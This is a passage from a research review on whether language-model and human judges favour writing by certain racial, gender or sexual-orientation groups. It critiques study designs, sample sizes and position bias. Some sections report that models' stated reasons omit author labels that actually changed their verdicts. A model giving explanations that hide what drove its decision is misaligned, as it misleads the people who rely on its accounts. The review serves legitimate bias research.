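The human judges agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.043 for race, −0.047 for gender and −0.011 for sexual orientation. If the judges had picked each group equally often, these values would mean that two judges agreed on about 36% of the problems for race and 30% for gender, compared with 33% by chance, and on 49% for sexual orientation, compared with 50% by chance.

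With only 50 problems and three readers, random choices would typically produce a kappa within about 0.06 of zero for three groups and within about 0.08 for two. All three results fall within these ranges.

One reader's pick was almost useless for predicting another's. The readers could still have shared a preference for a group, since kappa measures only agreement on particular stories. But the combined "human" preference averages three separate tastes, and a different panel could easily have produced a different average. On gender, two of the three readers leaned towards "man", so replacing one of them with someone like the third would have changed the majority.

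A two-out-of-three majority is also easy to get by chance. If each reader's favourite gender group were random, at least two of the three would still share a favourite 78% of the time.

The readers were asked to choose the best story, not to look for bias, so the low kappas measure disagreement about the stories. Kumar and colleagues instead interpret them as a sign that people perceive bias subjectively.

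The comparison also cannot establish "affinity bias" in the ordinary sense of favouring people who resemble oneself, which is how the paper's introduction uses the term. The ABS counts any uneven preference. Testing whether the readers favoured people like themselves would require comparing their choices with their own race, gender and sexual orientation, and the paper does not report doing this. It is hard to say what the equivalent comparison would be for a model.

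*MirrorStories* (2024), a later project by some of the same researchers, came closer to the ordinary meaning. It used language models to write 1,500 short stories personalised with details such as a name, gender, age, ethnicity, interest and moral. Twenty-six human judges found the personalised stories more engaging than generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic versions. Since the personalisation changed interests and morals as well as identity, these ratings can't show how much the identity details contributed.

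### How uneven an unbiased judge looks

An unbiased judge rarely scores exactly zero, for the same reason that 50 coin tosses rarely give exactly 25 heads. Consider a reader who chooses among three groups 50 times with no preference at all. Each group's share has an expected value of 1/3 and a standard deviation of

√[ (1/3 × 2/3) / 50 ] ≈ 0.067

The ABS combines three such deviations. Its average works out at about 0.06, and one unbiased reader in twenty would score above 0.12. The score shrinks as the number of choices grows:

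| Choices on the axis | Three groups: average by chance | Three groups: exceeded 1 time in 20 | Two groups: average by chance | Two groups: exceeded 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 360 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The paper doesn't specify whether the readers judged 50 problems on each axis or 50 in total, so the table includes a row for 17 choices. If they judged 50 in total, each axis had only about 17 problems, and an unbiased reader could easily have scored 0.2 on race, about the same as GPT-4's score across all tasks.

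Even with 50 choices per axis, a reader would have to pick the same racial group about 25 times, instead of the expected 16 or 17, to stand out from chance. Comparing a person with a model is harder because both sets of choices contain random variation. If they choose independently, their shares would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for a racial group, or about 20 for sexual orientation, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a person chose straight 55% of the time and a model chose queer 55% of the time, their shares would differ by only 10 points, so chance could easily explain why their preferences appear opposite.

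Combining the three readers' choices gives up to 150 choices per axis. This reduces random variation and makes it easier to tell whether these three people had a preference on average, but it doesn't help predict what a fourth person would choose.

Scores based on different numbers of choices aren't comparable either. Mixtral's gender score of 0.059 is typical for an unbiased reader making 50 choices, but well above what is typical for one making 360. The researchers did not find it significant, perhaps because their analysis of variance accounted for how much preferences differed from task to task, which the simple calculation here ignores. GPT-4's large scores are much too high to be due to chance by either method.

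### Showing judges their own profiles

Kumar and colleagues report that many of the human judges found the charts enlightening and that the charts led to some interesting conversations. This encouraged the researchers to start developing a web application that would give anyone a personal profile.

The judges' reactions are hard to interpret as evidence of detection. The panel had only three members, and the paper includes no record of what they thought their preferences were before they saw the charts. A judge who found a chart enlightening may have learned of a preference they hadn't noticed, or confirmed one they already suspected.

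The charts may also have made chance variation look like a preference. When an unbiased reader makes 50 choices among three groups, the most-chosen group gets about 40% of the picks on average, which looks like a favourite on a chart. A person who sees it may wonder where the preference came from, when another 50 stories might have produced a different one. An application that gives people such profiles would need to show them how uneven an unbiased reader's results usually look.

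### Texts that differ in more than identity

GPT-4's overall preferences aren't due to chance, but they may be due to differences between the texts. The researchers sorted some examples by how easily a reader could perceive the identity behind them.

- Imperceptible: the text contains no sign of the group, as in the three castle poems.
- Nuanced: the text hints at the group. In a riddle about an emperor, the white-prompted version associates the ruler with a colour that symbolises purity and elegance, while the Black-prompted ruler has skin that "is not fair". The Asian-prompted ruler is associated with dragons.
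- Obvious: the text mentions the identity outright. One haiku about stars refers to a "woman's heart", and another has the stars dancing "beyond gender".

The obvious examples show that the instruction not to emphasise identity sometimes failed. The model also sometimes seems to have used the identity term in the wrong sense. In a haiku written under the "straight" prompt, mountain peaks soar "straight to the sky", which has nothing to do with sexual orientation. A judge who chose this poem might like mountains or the poem's grand tone, but would hardly be expressing a preference for heterosexual writers.

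The same pair of haikus shows how quality can be confounded with identity. The haiku from the "queer" prompt follows the traditional English pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, while the one from the "straight" prompt has 5, 8 and 6. The first item in the haiku rubric is adherence to traditional structure. A judge who followed the rubric would have a good reason to pick the queer-prompted poem, and the ABS would count that choice towards a bias.

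One pair of poems can't show that queer-prompted texts were better in general, and the paper reports no measure of quality. The three levels could have helped isolate the effect of identity. If a judge preferred one group equally often in imperceptible and obvious texts, visible identity could hardly be the cause. If the preference appeared only in obvious texts, identity would be a much better explanation, though differences in plot and imagery might also affect the choice. The paper uses the levels to illustrate the kinds of text the models produced, but doesn't report scores for each one.

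Mixtral's nearly even split on sexual orientation is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the model had no preference, or that it preferred one group but the other group's texts were better, so the two effects cancelled out.

### The order of the choices

The models' preferences may also come from the order of the choices. In the one complete judging prompt that the paper prints, for haikus about stars, the second haiku mentions ebony and the third mentions Asia, which suggests that the order was white, Black, Asian. The paper's other examples also list the groups in a constant order (man, woman, non-binary; straight, queer). The researchers don't mention shuffling the choices.

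If the judging prompts always used this order, GPT-4's favourites (white, man and straight) were all listed first, and LLaMA-2's (Black, woman and queer) were all listed second. If favourites fell in random positions, one judge's favourites would share the same position on all three axes one time in nine, and this would happen for both judges one time in 81.

Some models of that period had this kind of habit. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), which Kumar and colleagues cite, found that GPT-4 tended to favour the first of two answers and ChatGPT the second. The order mattered more when GPT-4 gave the two answers similar scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested judges on pairs of similar answers, made by running the same model twice on the same question, and found strong position bias in every judge. Such a habit would have the most influence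 when the texts are very similar, as with three haikus about stars that the same model wrote under nearly identical prompts.

The order in which a judge sees two texts could easily produce scores as large as GPT-4's. On sexual orientation, GPT-4 scored 0.190, with "straight" as its favourite. A judge that ignored identity but picked the first text 69% of the time would get the same score and favourite if the straight-prompted text always came first.

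However, some evidence counts against this explanation. In very short stories, the models in many cases chose the Black-prompted text at least as often as the white-prompted one. In the sample that people also judged, the models preferred "non-binary" and "queer", which come last in the lists. If the order was the same there, a constant preference for the first choice can't explain these results. GPT-4's overall favourites are also the socially dominant group on each axis, while LLaMA-2's are not, so a real preference for or against dominant groups would produce the same pattern of positions.

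A model can, however, favour the first text in one task and a later text in another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions. The answer shown first won most of the time on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, which is close to an even split. Yet on 24 of the 29 questions, both judges significantly favoured one position or the other.

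Newer judges still show position bias, but its size varies widely. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose between pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found only a small effect when judges ranked five answers. Each position produced the top-ranked answer between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where an even split would be 20%. If each position had always held the same identity group's answer, this effect would have added only about 0.02 to an ABS.

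If the researchers shuffled the texts in the 2024 study, position can't explain the overall preferences. If they kept the order fixed, GPT-4's scores could reflect identity, position, the quality of the texts or a mixture of all three. Judging the same texts again in every possible order would separate the effect of position from the other two. The human readers would need to do this too, because people can also favor a text for its position.

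### The researchers' own limits, and their case for the method

Most of the limitations that Kumar and colleagues list are about coverage. They tested three identity axes, leaving out age, disability and religion, among others. They also tested only three models and expected others to show different patterns. Their tasks don't cover every kind of creative work, and short texts written in a controlled experiment may not resemble long ones or conversations in which a user keeps adding instructions. They also note that a numerical score can miss biases that depend on context. They don't list the size of the human panel, differences in quality between groups' texts or the order of the choices, which matter more for comparing people with models.

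The researchers justify the method by saying that earlier tests looked for open prejudice, such as toxic language or stereotyped answers to questions. A model can pass those tests and still tend to prefer one kind of story. They point to work on scholarship reviews and job interviews, where subtle preferences can affect decisions without anyone saying anything offensive. Such preferences can show up in open-ended tasks, and the templates make it easy to add themes, groups or models.

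The method also has an advantage over attaching different author labels to the same text, which can reveal only a reaction to the label. Real writers from different groups may differ in subject, imagery and voice. A judge could ignore authors' names and still consistently mark down stories about, say, emigration or coming out. In a writing competition, that would make some groups win less often.

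Identity-prompted texts can expose such a pattern, but they are an imperfect substitute for real writing because they show a model's idea of how a group writes. The dragon riddle and the jazz singer story suggest that this idea relies partly on stereotypes. A judge who rejects such a text may be rejecting the stereotype. A reader tired of seeing Asian rulers paired with dragons would lower the Asian share, and would affect the ABS in the same way as a reader who dislikes Asian writers.

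### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so it isn't known whether current judges have preferences like GPT-4's or LLaMA-2's. The nearest recent evidence is from Marioriyad and colleagues, who found that labels giving the author's gender had negligible effects on six models' verdicts about creative texts, with no consistent direction. This doesn't show how the same models would react to the differences in content that identity prompts produce.

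Newer models can show more bias than older ones. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured how closely traits such as gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with class, education, occupation and interests in characters invented by 12 models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the lowest average bias scores, and the later GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series had the highest. These scores only measure bias in writing, though, and a model can lean one way as a writer and the other way as a judge, as LLaMA-2 did.

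## One news article under nine author profiles, rated by people and models

The stories that Kumar and colleagues showed their judges differed in plot and imagery as well as identity. Cheong and colleagues avoided this problem by having 1,970 people and two language models rate the same health news article, which a person had written. They varied the author's stated race and gender, and a note about the use of AI.

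The text was journalism, so the results may not hold for fiction or poetry. Readers of health news have good reason to care about the author's expertise, because they read partly to find out what is true. Expertise matters much less in a poem about rain, but identity may matter more in fiction, since a first-person story about growing up Black prompts readers to think about who wrote it.

The study still has some bearing on creative writing. One of the ratings was for writing quality, which matters in creative writing too, and a judge who rates the same prose higher under a different author profile could do the same with a story. The study also compares people and models unusually directly, because both rated the same text under the same profiles on the same scale.

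### Eighteen versions of one page

Each participant saw the article with the author's photo, name, pronouns and a short biography. There were nine author profiles, one for each combination of race (East Asian, Black or white) and gender (man, woman or non-binary). Each profile had two versions, one with a note that AI tools had assisted in creating the article, followed by the date of its statistics, and one with only the date. About 109 participants read each of the resulting 18 versions.

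Participants first had to pick out the evidence and recommendations in each paragraph, a task meant to disguise the purpose of the study. They then rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy, comprehensive and well written the article was, and how likely they were to share it. The paper reports the results as a single "perception score", so readers can't tell whether an author's identity affected ratings of writing and trust differently.

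Each reader saw only one version, because people in the pilot had realised the study was about bias. About 22 people still guessed this in the final study. The researchers had planned to include Hispanic authors, but participants kept misidentifying them even when the profile included a location and an area of expertise.

At the end, 73.4% of participants correctly recalled the author's gender, 78.4% the author's race and 78.8% whether there was a note about AI. Only 52.7% got all three right. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. If everyone who hadn't noticed the author's race picked one of the three at random, about 68% had noticed it, and the same calculation gives 60% for gender. A label can hardly influence people who don't notice it, so a preference of 0.20 points among those who noticed the author's race would average about 0.14 across all readers.

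The models were GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both now old. Each produced 1,260 ratings using a range of prompts, or 70 for each version of the page. The 2,520 "LLM raters" in the paper's abstract are really these two models, each prompted many times. More ratings from them make the results for these two models more precise but provide no information about other models.

Cheong and colleagues say both models could process the author's photo, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the name of a text-only model. The version that accepts images is called Qwen2.5-VL. Either the paper shortened the name or this model judged the authors from the text of their profiles alone.

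### What each judge preferred

| | Readers | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the AI note | Lower by less than 0.15 (p = 0.021) | −0.112 (p = 0.002) | −0.133 (p = 0.026) |
| Preference without the note | No test reported | Black authors 0.137 above Asian authors | Women 0.133 above men |
| Same preference with the note | No test reported | Much weaker (p = 0.0435) | No longer significant |

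People and models both rated the article lower when they read that AI had helped with it. Newer models may not do this. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers of research papers did not significantly penalise disclosed AI assistance, though they did penalise papers credited to an AI author.

GPT-4o-mini's preference concerned race, while Qwen's concerned gender. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the gap between Black and white authors, which is the comparison most research on racial bias makes, so the 0.137-point figure can't be used as a measure of it.

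Both gaps are small on a seven-point scale. Rescaled to the five-point scale of the poetry experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's gap would be about 0.09 points. The students' slight shift towards white names over Black ones was roughly a third to half that size.

The researchers found no significant evidence that readers' penalty for using AI depended on the author's race or gender. They write that only the models showed "demographic interaction effects", meaning that the gap in ratings between authors changed when the AI note appeared.

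But readers could share a model's preference without showing any interaction. Suppose they rated Black authors 0.2 points above Asian authors both with and without the note. The penalty for using AI would then be the same for both groups, so the interaction would be zero, but readers would have a larger racial preference than GPT-4o-mini. Ruling this out requires directly comparing readers' average ratings of the different authors, and the paper reports no such test.

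In other research on people, Gai and colleagues found that the effect of disclosing AI use depended on the author's gender, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), a study of code review. The code-review study could not test this because it kept the gender of the code's authors ambiguous, but its participants did rate the same code differently when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

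### Could the study have detected the models' preferences in readers?

A test that finds no preference is informative only if it would probably have found one that existed. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of a significant result, and the smallest gap between two groups of readers that gives them this chance is

(1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of readers in each group, and SD is the standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of how much readers differ. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, and adding 0.84 raises the chance of crossing it from 50% to 80%.

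If the 1,970 readers were evenly divided, about 328 saw an author of each race without the AI note. The paper does not give the standard deviation, but if it is 1.2, the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/328), or about 0.26 points. That is almost twice either model's preference.

The same assumption gives the following results for other comparisons.

| Comparison among readers | Readers per group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
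|---|---|---|
| Two races, with and without the AI note combined | 657 | 0.19 |
| Two races, without the AI note | 328 | 0.26 |
| Change in the gap between two races when the note appears | 328 | 0.37 |
| Black women and white women, without the AI note | 109 | 0.45 |

If readers had exactly GPT-4o-mini's preference, this study would have had about a 30% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,200 readers per race without the AI note, instead of 328.

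The test for an interaction, the only one of these that the paper reports for readers, is even weaker. If the AI note had lowered Black authors' ratings by 0.25 points and left Asian authors' ratings unchanged, the study would have missed the difference about half the time. The researchers originally asked whether disclosing AI use hurts some groups more than others, and their result rules out only large differences.

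The assumed standard deviation of 1.2 is compatible with the published results. The penalty for using AI was below 0.15 points with a p-value of 0.021, which in a simple comparison of two equal groups implies a standard deviation below about 1.44. The smallest detectable racial gap without the note would be 0.32 points at a standard deviation of 1.44 and 0.22 points at 1.0. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.137, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.63, which would be unusually low for ratings on a seven-point scale.

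The models' preferences were easier to detect because their ratings varied less. GPT-4o-mini gave about 210 ratings to authors of each race without the AI note, fewer than the readers did. For a gap of 0.137 to reach p < 0.001 with that many ratings, the standard deviation must have been below about 0.43, assuming the ratings are independent. Cheong and colleagues similarly suggest that models' more stable answers may make their biases "more legible".

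A significant result for a model and a non-significant one for people also don't show that the two differ. Showing that requires a test of the difference between them. Suppose readers had given Black and Asian authors the same average rating. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the gap between those averages would be about 0.09 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.137 points would then be only about 1.5 standard errors from the readers' gap of zero, short of the usual threshold of about two. So even equal ratings from these readers would not have ruled out that people share the model's preference.

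### Other experiments with news readers

Earlier experiments give no strong reason to assume that the readers' true gap was zero. Klaas and Boukes found in *A woman’s got to write what a woman’s got to write* (2022) that readers considered news articles more credible when a man had written them, especially on stereotypically male topics. This preference, the opposite of Qwen's, was stronger among women than men. But Leipzig University (2022) describes an experiment with 417 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland on the journalist's gender, the topic and sexist reader comments, which did not find the expected effects on credibility.

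One result on race matches the direction of GPT-4o-mini's preference. In *Investigating the effects of a physician's race and gender on user engagement*, 676 people saw news about COVID-19 vaccination that featured a doctor. They engaged more with it when the doctor was African American or Latinx than when the doctor was white, and the doctor's gender made no difference to credibility. The doctor was a source in the story, not its author, but the finding shows that readers of health news can favour a Black expert. If something similar happened in the study by Cheong and colleagues, it would most likely affect answers to the question about sharing the article, and the effect could be weaker in the combined score.

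Race and gender can also interact in how people judge others. Eom, Molder and colleagues (2025), in *Race and gender biases persist in public perceptions of scientists' credibility*, surveyed 1,637 Americans and found that Black women scientists had more difficulty than their peers being seen as warm and competent. Cheong and colleagues had about 109 readers for each combination of race, gender and AI note, too few to reliably detect a preference of this kind unless it was close to half a point.

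Readers can also take in an author's profile without changing their judgement. In an experiment reported by Nieman Lab, 634 people read a biography of an invented science reporter and then a story about a superbug under his name. A personal photo and personal details made them feel they knew him better but did not change their attitude to his news organisation. The high recall of race and gender in the study by Cheong and colleagues is therefore not evidence that either influenced the ratings.

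### Biographies that made some authors better qualified

To make the authors' identities more noticeable, the researchers gave them related expertise, for example in inclusive healthcare within Black and LGBTQIA+ communities.

For a health article, knowledge of healthcare in Black communities is also a professional qualification. Someone who has it may know more about health than the average reporter, so a judge who trusts that person's article more may not be reacting to race. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe the general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. When people learn one fact, they revise their beliefs about others. If an experiment calls a country "a democracy", for example, participants also change their guess about where it is. The effect of the label then includes the effect of everything they inferred from it. Here the biographies stated the expertise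 outright, so judges did not even have to infer it.

This could account for GPT-4o-mini's preference for Black authors, depending on how relevant the expertise in the Asian authors' biographies was. It could also explain why the gap shrank when the AI note appeared, because the author's knowledge matters less when AI seems to have written part of the article.

Expertise is a less convincing explanation for Qwen's preference. The example in the paper suggests that non-binary authors were among those with relevant expertise, yet Qwen rated women above both non-binary authors and men. Expertise would explain this only if the women's biographies also included something especially useful for the article.

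The four ratings could help to separate these explanations. An expert's article may deserve more trust, but the same text is no better written when an expert is named as its author. A preference that appeared only in the trust ratings would fit the expertise explanation, while an equally large preference in the writing ratings would suggest that the judge's opinion of the author had influenced the judge's opinion of the prose.

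Models don't overlook a name in their prompt as people can, so the researchers could have had them rate the article again with no expertise listed, or with the same expertise listed for all nine authors. Any remaining racial preference would be much harder to attribute to differences in qualifications.

### Did training push the models too far?

Cheong and colleagues suggest that the models' preferences "may reflect an alignment-driven over-correction". Alignment is the training that teaches a language model, after it has learned to predict text, to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. On this account, alignment teaches models to avoid prejudice against marginalised groups, and some models learn to favour those groups instead. The researchers call the loss of the preference under the AI note "vanishing alignment", because a small change in context seems to switch off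 what the model learned.

Their experiment doesn't test this, since it has no ratings from before either model's second stage of training. The results also fit the idea only partly. If training over-rewarded marginalised groups in general, non-binary authors should have gained too, but Qwen placed them below women. The idea also gives no reason to expect one model to react mainly to race and the other mainly to gender.

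The best test comes from a hiring study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), in which 29 models chose between pairs of job candidates in 177 occupations. Each CV had versions that stated different genders, races and disability statuses. For ten of the models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers could compare the finished model with the version trained only to predict text.

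The second stage of training increased the preferences. Across the ten pairs, the early versions chose women about 3% more often than equally qualified men, and the finished versions about 13% more often. The advantage of Black candidates over white candidates rose from about 2% to 10%. Employers showed the opposite racial preference in earlier experiments that sent them fictitious applications, giving Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones.

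These results support the view that later training matters, but "over-correction" may be the wrong name for what it did. Nothing in the CVs had much effect on the early versions' choices, which were close to random, though they already slightly favoured women and Black candidates. With training, the weight given to education, experience, grades and skills grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier size, while the weight of being a woman or Black grew about fivefold. Most of the increase for women and Black candidates could therefore come from the models choosing less randomly, which magnifies any preference they already had.

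Finished models chose disabled candidates less often, and training more than doubled this penalty, which a general push towards marginalised groups would not produce. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training data for the Olmo 3 models. Among the safety examples, conversations arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This suggests that models learn to favour the particular groups defended in their training data. But this evidence covers only three groups in one dataset, and none of them is Asian or non-binary.

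Another comparison of models before and after this training found less change. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored expertise in models' responses to prompts that named a demographic group and an occupation. The training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same. One exception was a Gemma 2 model, whose score for white people fell.

Models commonly show preferences in the same direction as those in the news study. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for factors that changed seven models' decisions but that the models didn't mention in their reasons. In the hiring task, every gender bias they found favoured women and every race bias favoured Black applicants. These biases changed acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

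The surrounding words can change the size of these preferences and even reverse them. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models scored non-white candidates higher than white ones when a job advert used inclusive language, by as much as 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When the advert used coded language about fitting in, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower. The biographies in the news study may have had a similar influence, since at least some mentioned inclusive healthcare. If so, the same models might show a smaller or different preference for a short story with only a name above it.

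The obvious next test would be to run the early version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same news article, but equal ratings for men and women would be hard to interpret. A model that barely distinguishes a strong CV from a weak one might also give ratings that have little to do with the article, and it would then show no preference for women for that reason alone. The test would be more informative if the early version were first shown to rate good articles above bad ones.

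## Swapped author labels: tests on language models alone

The news experiment kept the wording the same, but its only text was a health article. Other researchers have put different author labels on a wider range of texts. Their results are evidence about whether language models have identity preferences at all when the wording doesn't change. They can't show whether people share those preferences, because the researchers tested only models.

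### A hundred pairs of stories

Marioriyad and colleagues appear to have run the only 2026 test of race and gender labels on fiction, and there seems to be none on poetry. They took 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench, the collection that Fein and colleagues used to measure agreement with readers, and 100 pairs from ELI5, a set of Reddit answers that explain factual matters in simple terms. Six models picked the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason, then repeated the task with the two author labels swapped.

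They measured how much more often a model picked the first text when it had one label than when it had the other. If a model picks the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when the story's author is labelled "educated" and in 40 when the author is labelled "uneducated", the shift is 20 points towards "educated". A tendency to pick whichever text comes first adds about the same amount to both numbers, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

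Race and gender labels barely changed the models' choices between creative texts. The shifts for gender ranged from 6 points towards women for Claude 3 Haiku to 1 point towards men for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Race labels did not change GPT-4o's choices at all, and their largest effect was a shift of 8 points towards the "Black" label for Llama 3. Labels giving the author's education or the date of writing had much larger effects on the same stories.

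| Model | Shift towards "educated" | Reasons mentioning education | Shift towards "2025" over "1950" | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5% | 14 | 0% |

The models clearly used the statements about the authors, so skipping those lines can't explain why race and gender had such small effects.

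These shifts can be converted to the Affinity Bias Score that Kumar and colleagues used. Llama 3's 8-point shift on race means that it chose the favoured label 54% of the time, because half of the shift comes from each of the two rounds. This gives a score of 0.04. Claude's gender shift gives 0.03 and Qwen's education shift gives 0.37. GPT-4 scored 0.190 on sexual orientation when it judged identity-prompted texts, several times the score of any model here on race or gender.

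Of the six models, GPT-4o is the closest to the older judge, GPT-4. GPT-4 had favoured texts written under "white" and "man" prompts, but GPT-4o's scores shifted 0 points on race and 2 points towards women when only the labels changed. This is weak evidence because the two models differ and judged different texts, but it fits the suspicion that GPT-4's scores depended more on the content or order of the texts than on the imagined author's identity.

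### A shift of zero can hide many reversals

Marioriyad and colleagues define their "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. Their tables instead report the difference in first-text choices described above. Some of the values are negative because a difference, unlike a share, can be below zero.

The two measures can be far apart. Let *a* be the percentage of pairs in which the model picks whichever text has the first label, and *b* the percentage in which it picks whichever text has the second. Then

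share of verdicts that change = a + b

shift in the tables = a − b

GPT-4o's shift of 0 on race could mean that the labels never changed a verdict, or that they changed 20 of the 100, ten in each direction. In the second case, some stories would still have lost because of a racial label. A model that always chose the first story, regardless of quality or label, would also score zero.

The missing counts also make it hard to tell which of the small shifts are real. Llama 3's 8-point shift, for example, could come from eight reversals towards the "Black" label and none towards "white", or from 14 towards "Black" and six towards "white". Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the first less than 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second about 11% of the time.

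Four of the six models leaned towards the "Black" label, by 3 to 8 points, and four leaned towards women, by 2 to 6. Other researchers found preferences in the same direction in hiring tasks. But all six models read the same 100 pairs, so their results are not independent, and the racial shifts on the factual texts went in both directions.

Counting reversals alone would have its own problem, because a model may change its verdict even when its input stays the same. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) measured how often CVs dropped off a five-place shortlist after a change in the applicant's demographic details. With GPT-6 Luna, this happened between 24.5% and 50.0% of the time, depending on the detail, and 29.6% of the time when the model ran again on the same CVs. Such random reversals inflate *a* + *b* but tend to cancel in *a* − *b*. Marioriyad and colleagues reduced them by keeping the models'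 temperature at zero. A full account would still need both figures, plus the number of reversals when the labels aren't swapped.

### Labels missing from the models' reasons

On creative texts, the models mentioned the label in only about 2% of their reasons, against about 10% on factual ones. That average includes gender, which no model ever mentioned, but gender hardly affected the verdicts, so the models were not wrong to leave it out.

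The education label is a better test because it had a large influence. Qwen's shift of 74 points means that swapping the labels reversed at least 74 of its 100 verdicts. Education came up in only 26 (13%) of the 200 reasons it gave over the two rounds. At least 48 reversed pairs therefore had no mention of education in either reason, even if each of those 26 belonged to a different reversed pair. The date of writing shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but none of its reasons mentioned the date.

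Conversely, on the factual texts, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma in 25%, yet their racial shifts were −3 and 0 points. So whether a model mentions race in its reasons doesn't show whether race affected its verdict.

Arcuschin and colleagues found the same kind of omission in a task where the model reasons step by step before deciding. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but when the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In one pair with identical debt-to-income ratios, it treated the ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A story judge could similarly praise a plain style as "restrained" under one name and criticise it as "flat" under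 another.

Such factors do sometimes appear in models' stated reasons. In their search, Arcuschin and colleagues discarded many suspected biases because each appeared in the model's stated reasons for more than 30% of the reversed decisions.

A model's internal activity may show a label's influence even when its stated reasons don't mention it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the numbers that models compute internally while scoring answers to questions. They compared each answer with a version that had an irrelevant change, such as an added note that flattered or discredited its source. These changes shifted the internal numbers in characteristic directions. Shifting a model's numbers in one of these directions made it give biased scores to unaltered answers, and shifting them the opposite way restored the original scores of altered answers.

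The same measurements helped predict which answers a judge would mark down unfairly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.82 on three new sets of questions, compared with about 0.63 for predictions based on the text alone. The social labels in this study were extreme, such as a note that an answer came from "an extremist". The method needs access to a model's internals, and no one seems to have tried it with race or gender labels on stories.

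### A name that helps one text and hurts another

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, the Cardiff economist Sergey Popov tested label effects one text at a time. He used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which are much newer than the six models above. He gave them four documents he had written and never put online, and asked them to score the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Only the filename varied, for example "Document_from_Sergey.md" or "Document_from_Chen.md". Each model scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames, in a separate conversation every time.

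These are the differences between the average scores under "Chen" and "Sergey". A positive number means that the document scored higher under "Chen".

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an economics exam question | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Part of a book for the general public | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Overview of junior chess in Wales | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
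| Assignment for a teaching certificate | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Gemini's preference between the two names differed from text to text, although it seems nearly indifferent from the averages alone. "Chen" gained 0.24 points on the exam answer and lost 0.35 on the book. With standard errors of 0.04 and 0.03, neither result is likely to be chance. Regardless of direction, Gemini's typical gap was about 0.18 points, more than three times the size of its average.

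The exam answer is the only document on which no model preferred "Sergey", though GPT-6.1 Sol's difference there was too small to be sure of. The models may associate a Chinese name with skill in mathematical subjects. But the exam answer is also by far the shortest document, at 340 words, and with only one document of each kind, there is no way to tell whether the subject, the length or something else made the difference. Two names are also too few to test the effect of race. "Sergey" suggests a Russian, and a different pair might have produced different gaps.

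Four documents are too few to show how common such effects are, so Popov had models from the same three companies write 90 more texts and tested eight filenames on them. He then split the variation caused by labels into two parts. One is persistent: a label raises or lowers scores by the same amount on every text. The other is text-specific: the amount by which a label's effect on a given text departs from that label's average. The persistent share is

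variance of the average label effects / (variance of the average label effects + variance of the text-specific departures)

| Judge | Persistent share, 4 human-written texts | Persistent share, 90 model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.3% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.4% | 62.7% |

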